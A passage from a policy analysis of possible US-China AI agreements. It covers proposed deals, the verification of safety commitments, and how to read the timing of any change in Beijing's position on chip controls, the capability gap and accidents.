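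Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes threatening trade restrictions to get it to accept a mutual one. That might produce an agreement, but it would be a bad test of Beijing's attitude, because China might sign only to avoid the restrictions. Amodei's newer proposals are more promising as a test. In November he suggested American legislation based on five principles, which include a speed limit on AI that improves itself but no chip controls. Such a law would put American companies under a limit that Beijing had not asked for and did not have to match. But Amodei still wanted Washington to maintain export controls, so China would still see the two policies as linked.

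Any of these offers would need better verification than now exists. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development, and Singer warns that the science behind such tools is at an early stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines past cooperation to find out how far the two countries could check shared safety commitments. Its Chinese and Western authors do not speak for their governments, but Chinese participation shows that the subject is not off limits.

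If Beijing accepted a single offer, however fair, observers could not tell why unless chip controls, the capability gap and perceived danger had changed at different times.

| What changes | What stays about the same | Explanation that gains if Beijing softens |
|---|---|---|
| Washington lifts major chip controls | The gap and the perceived danger | American policy caused the framing |
| Chinese models catch up in general ability and hacking | The controls and the perceived danger | Catching up softens the framing |
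| A Chinese model causes a serious accident | The controls and the gap | Perceived danger matters more than rank |

The timing of a shift in Beijing's language may help distinguish the three views. Accidents and changes in controls have specific dates, so a shift within weeks of either would be informative. A capability gap closes over many months and by different amounts on different measures, which makes the softening view the hardest of the three to confirm. Confirming it would require Chinese officials to accept limits while the controls stayed in place and no recent event had alarmed them.
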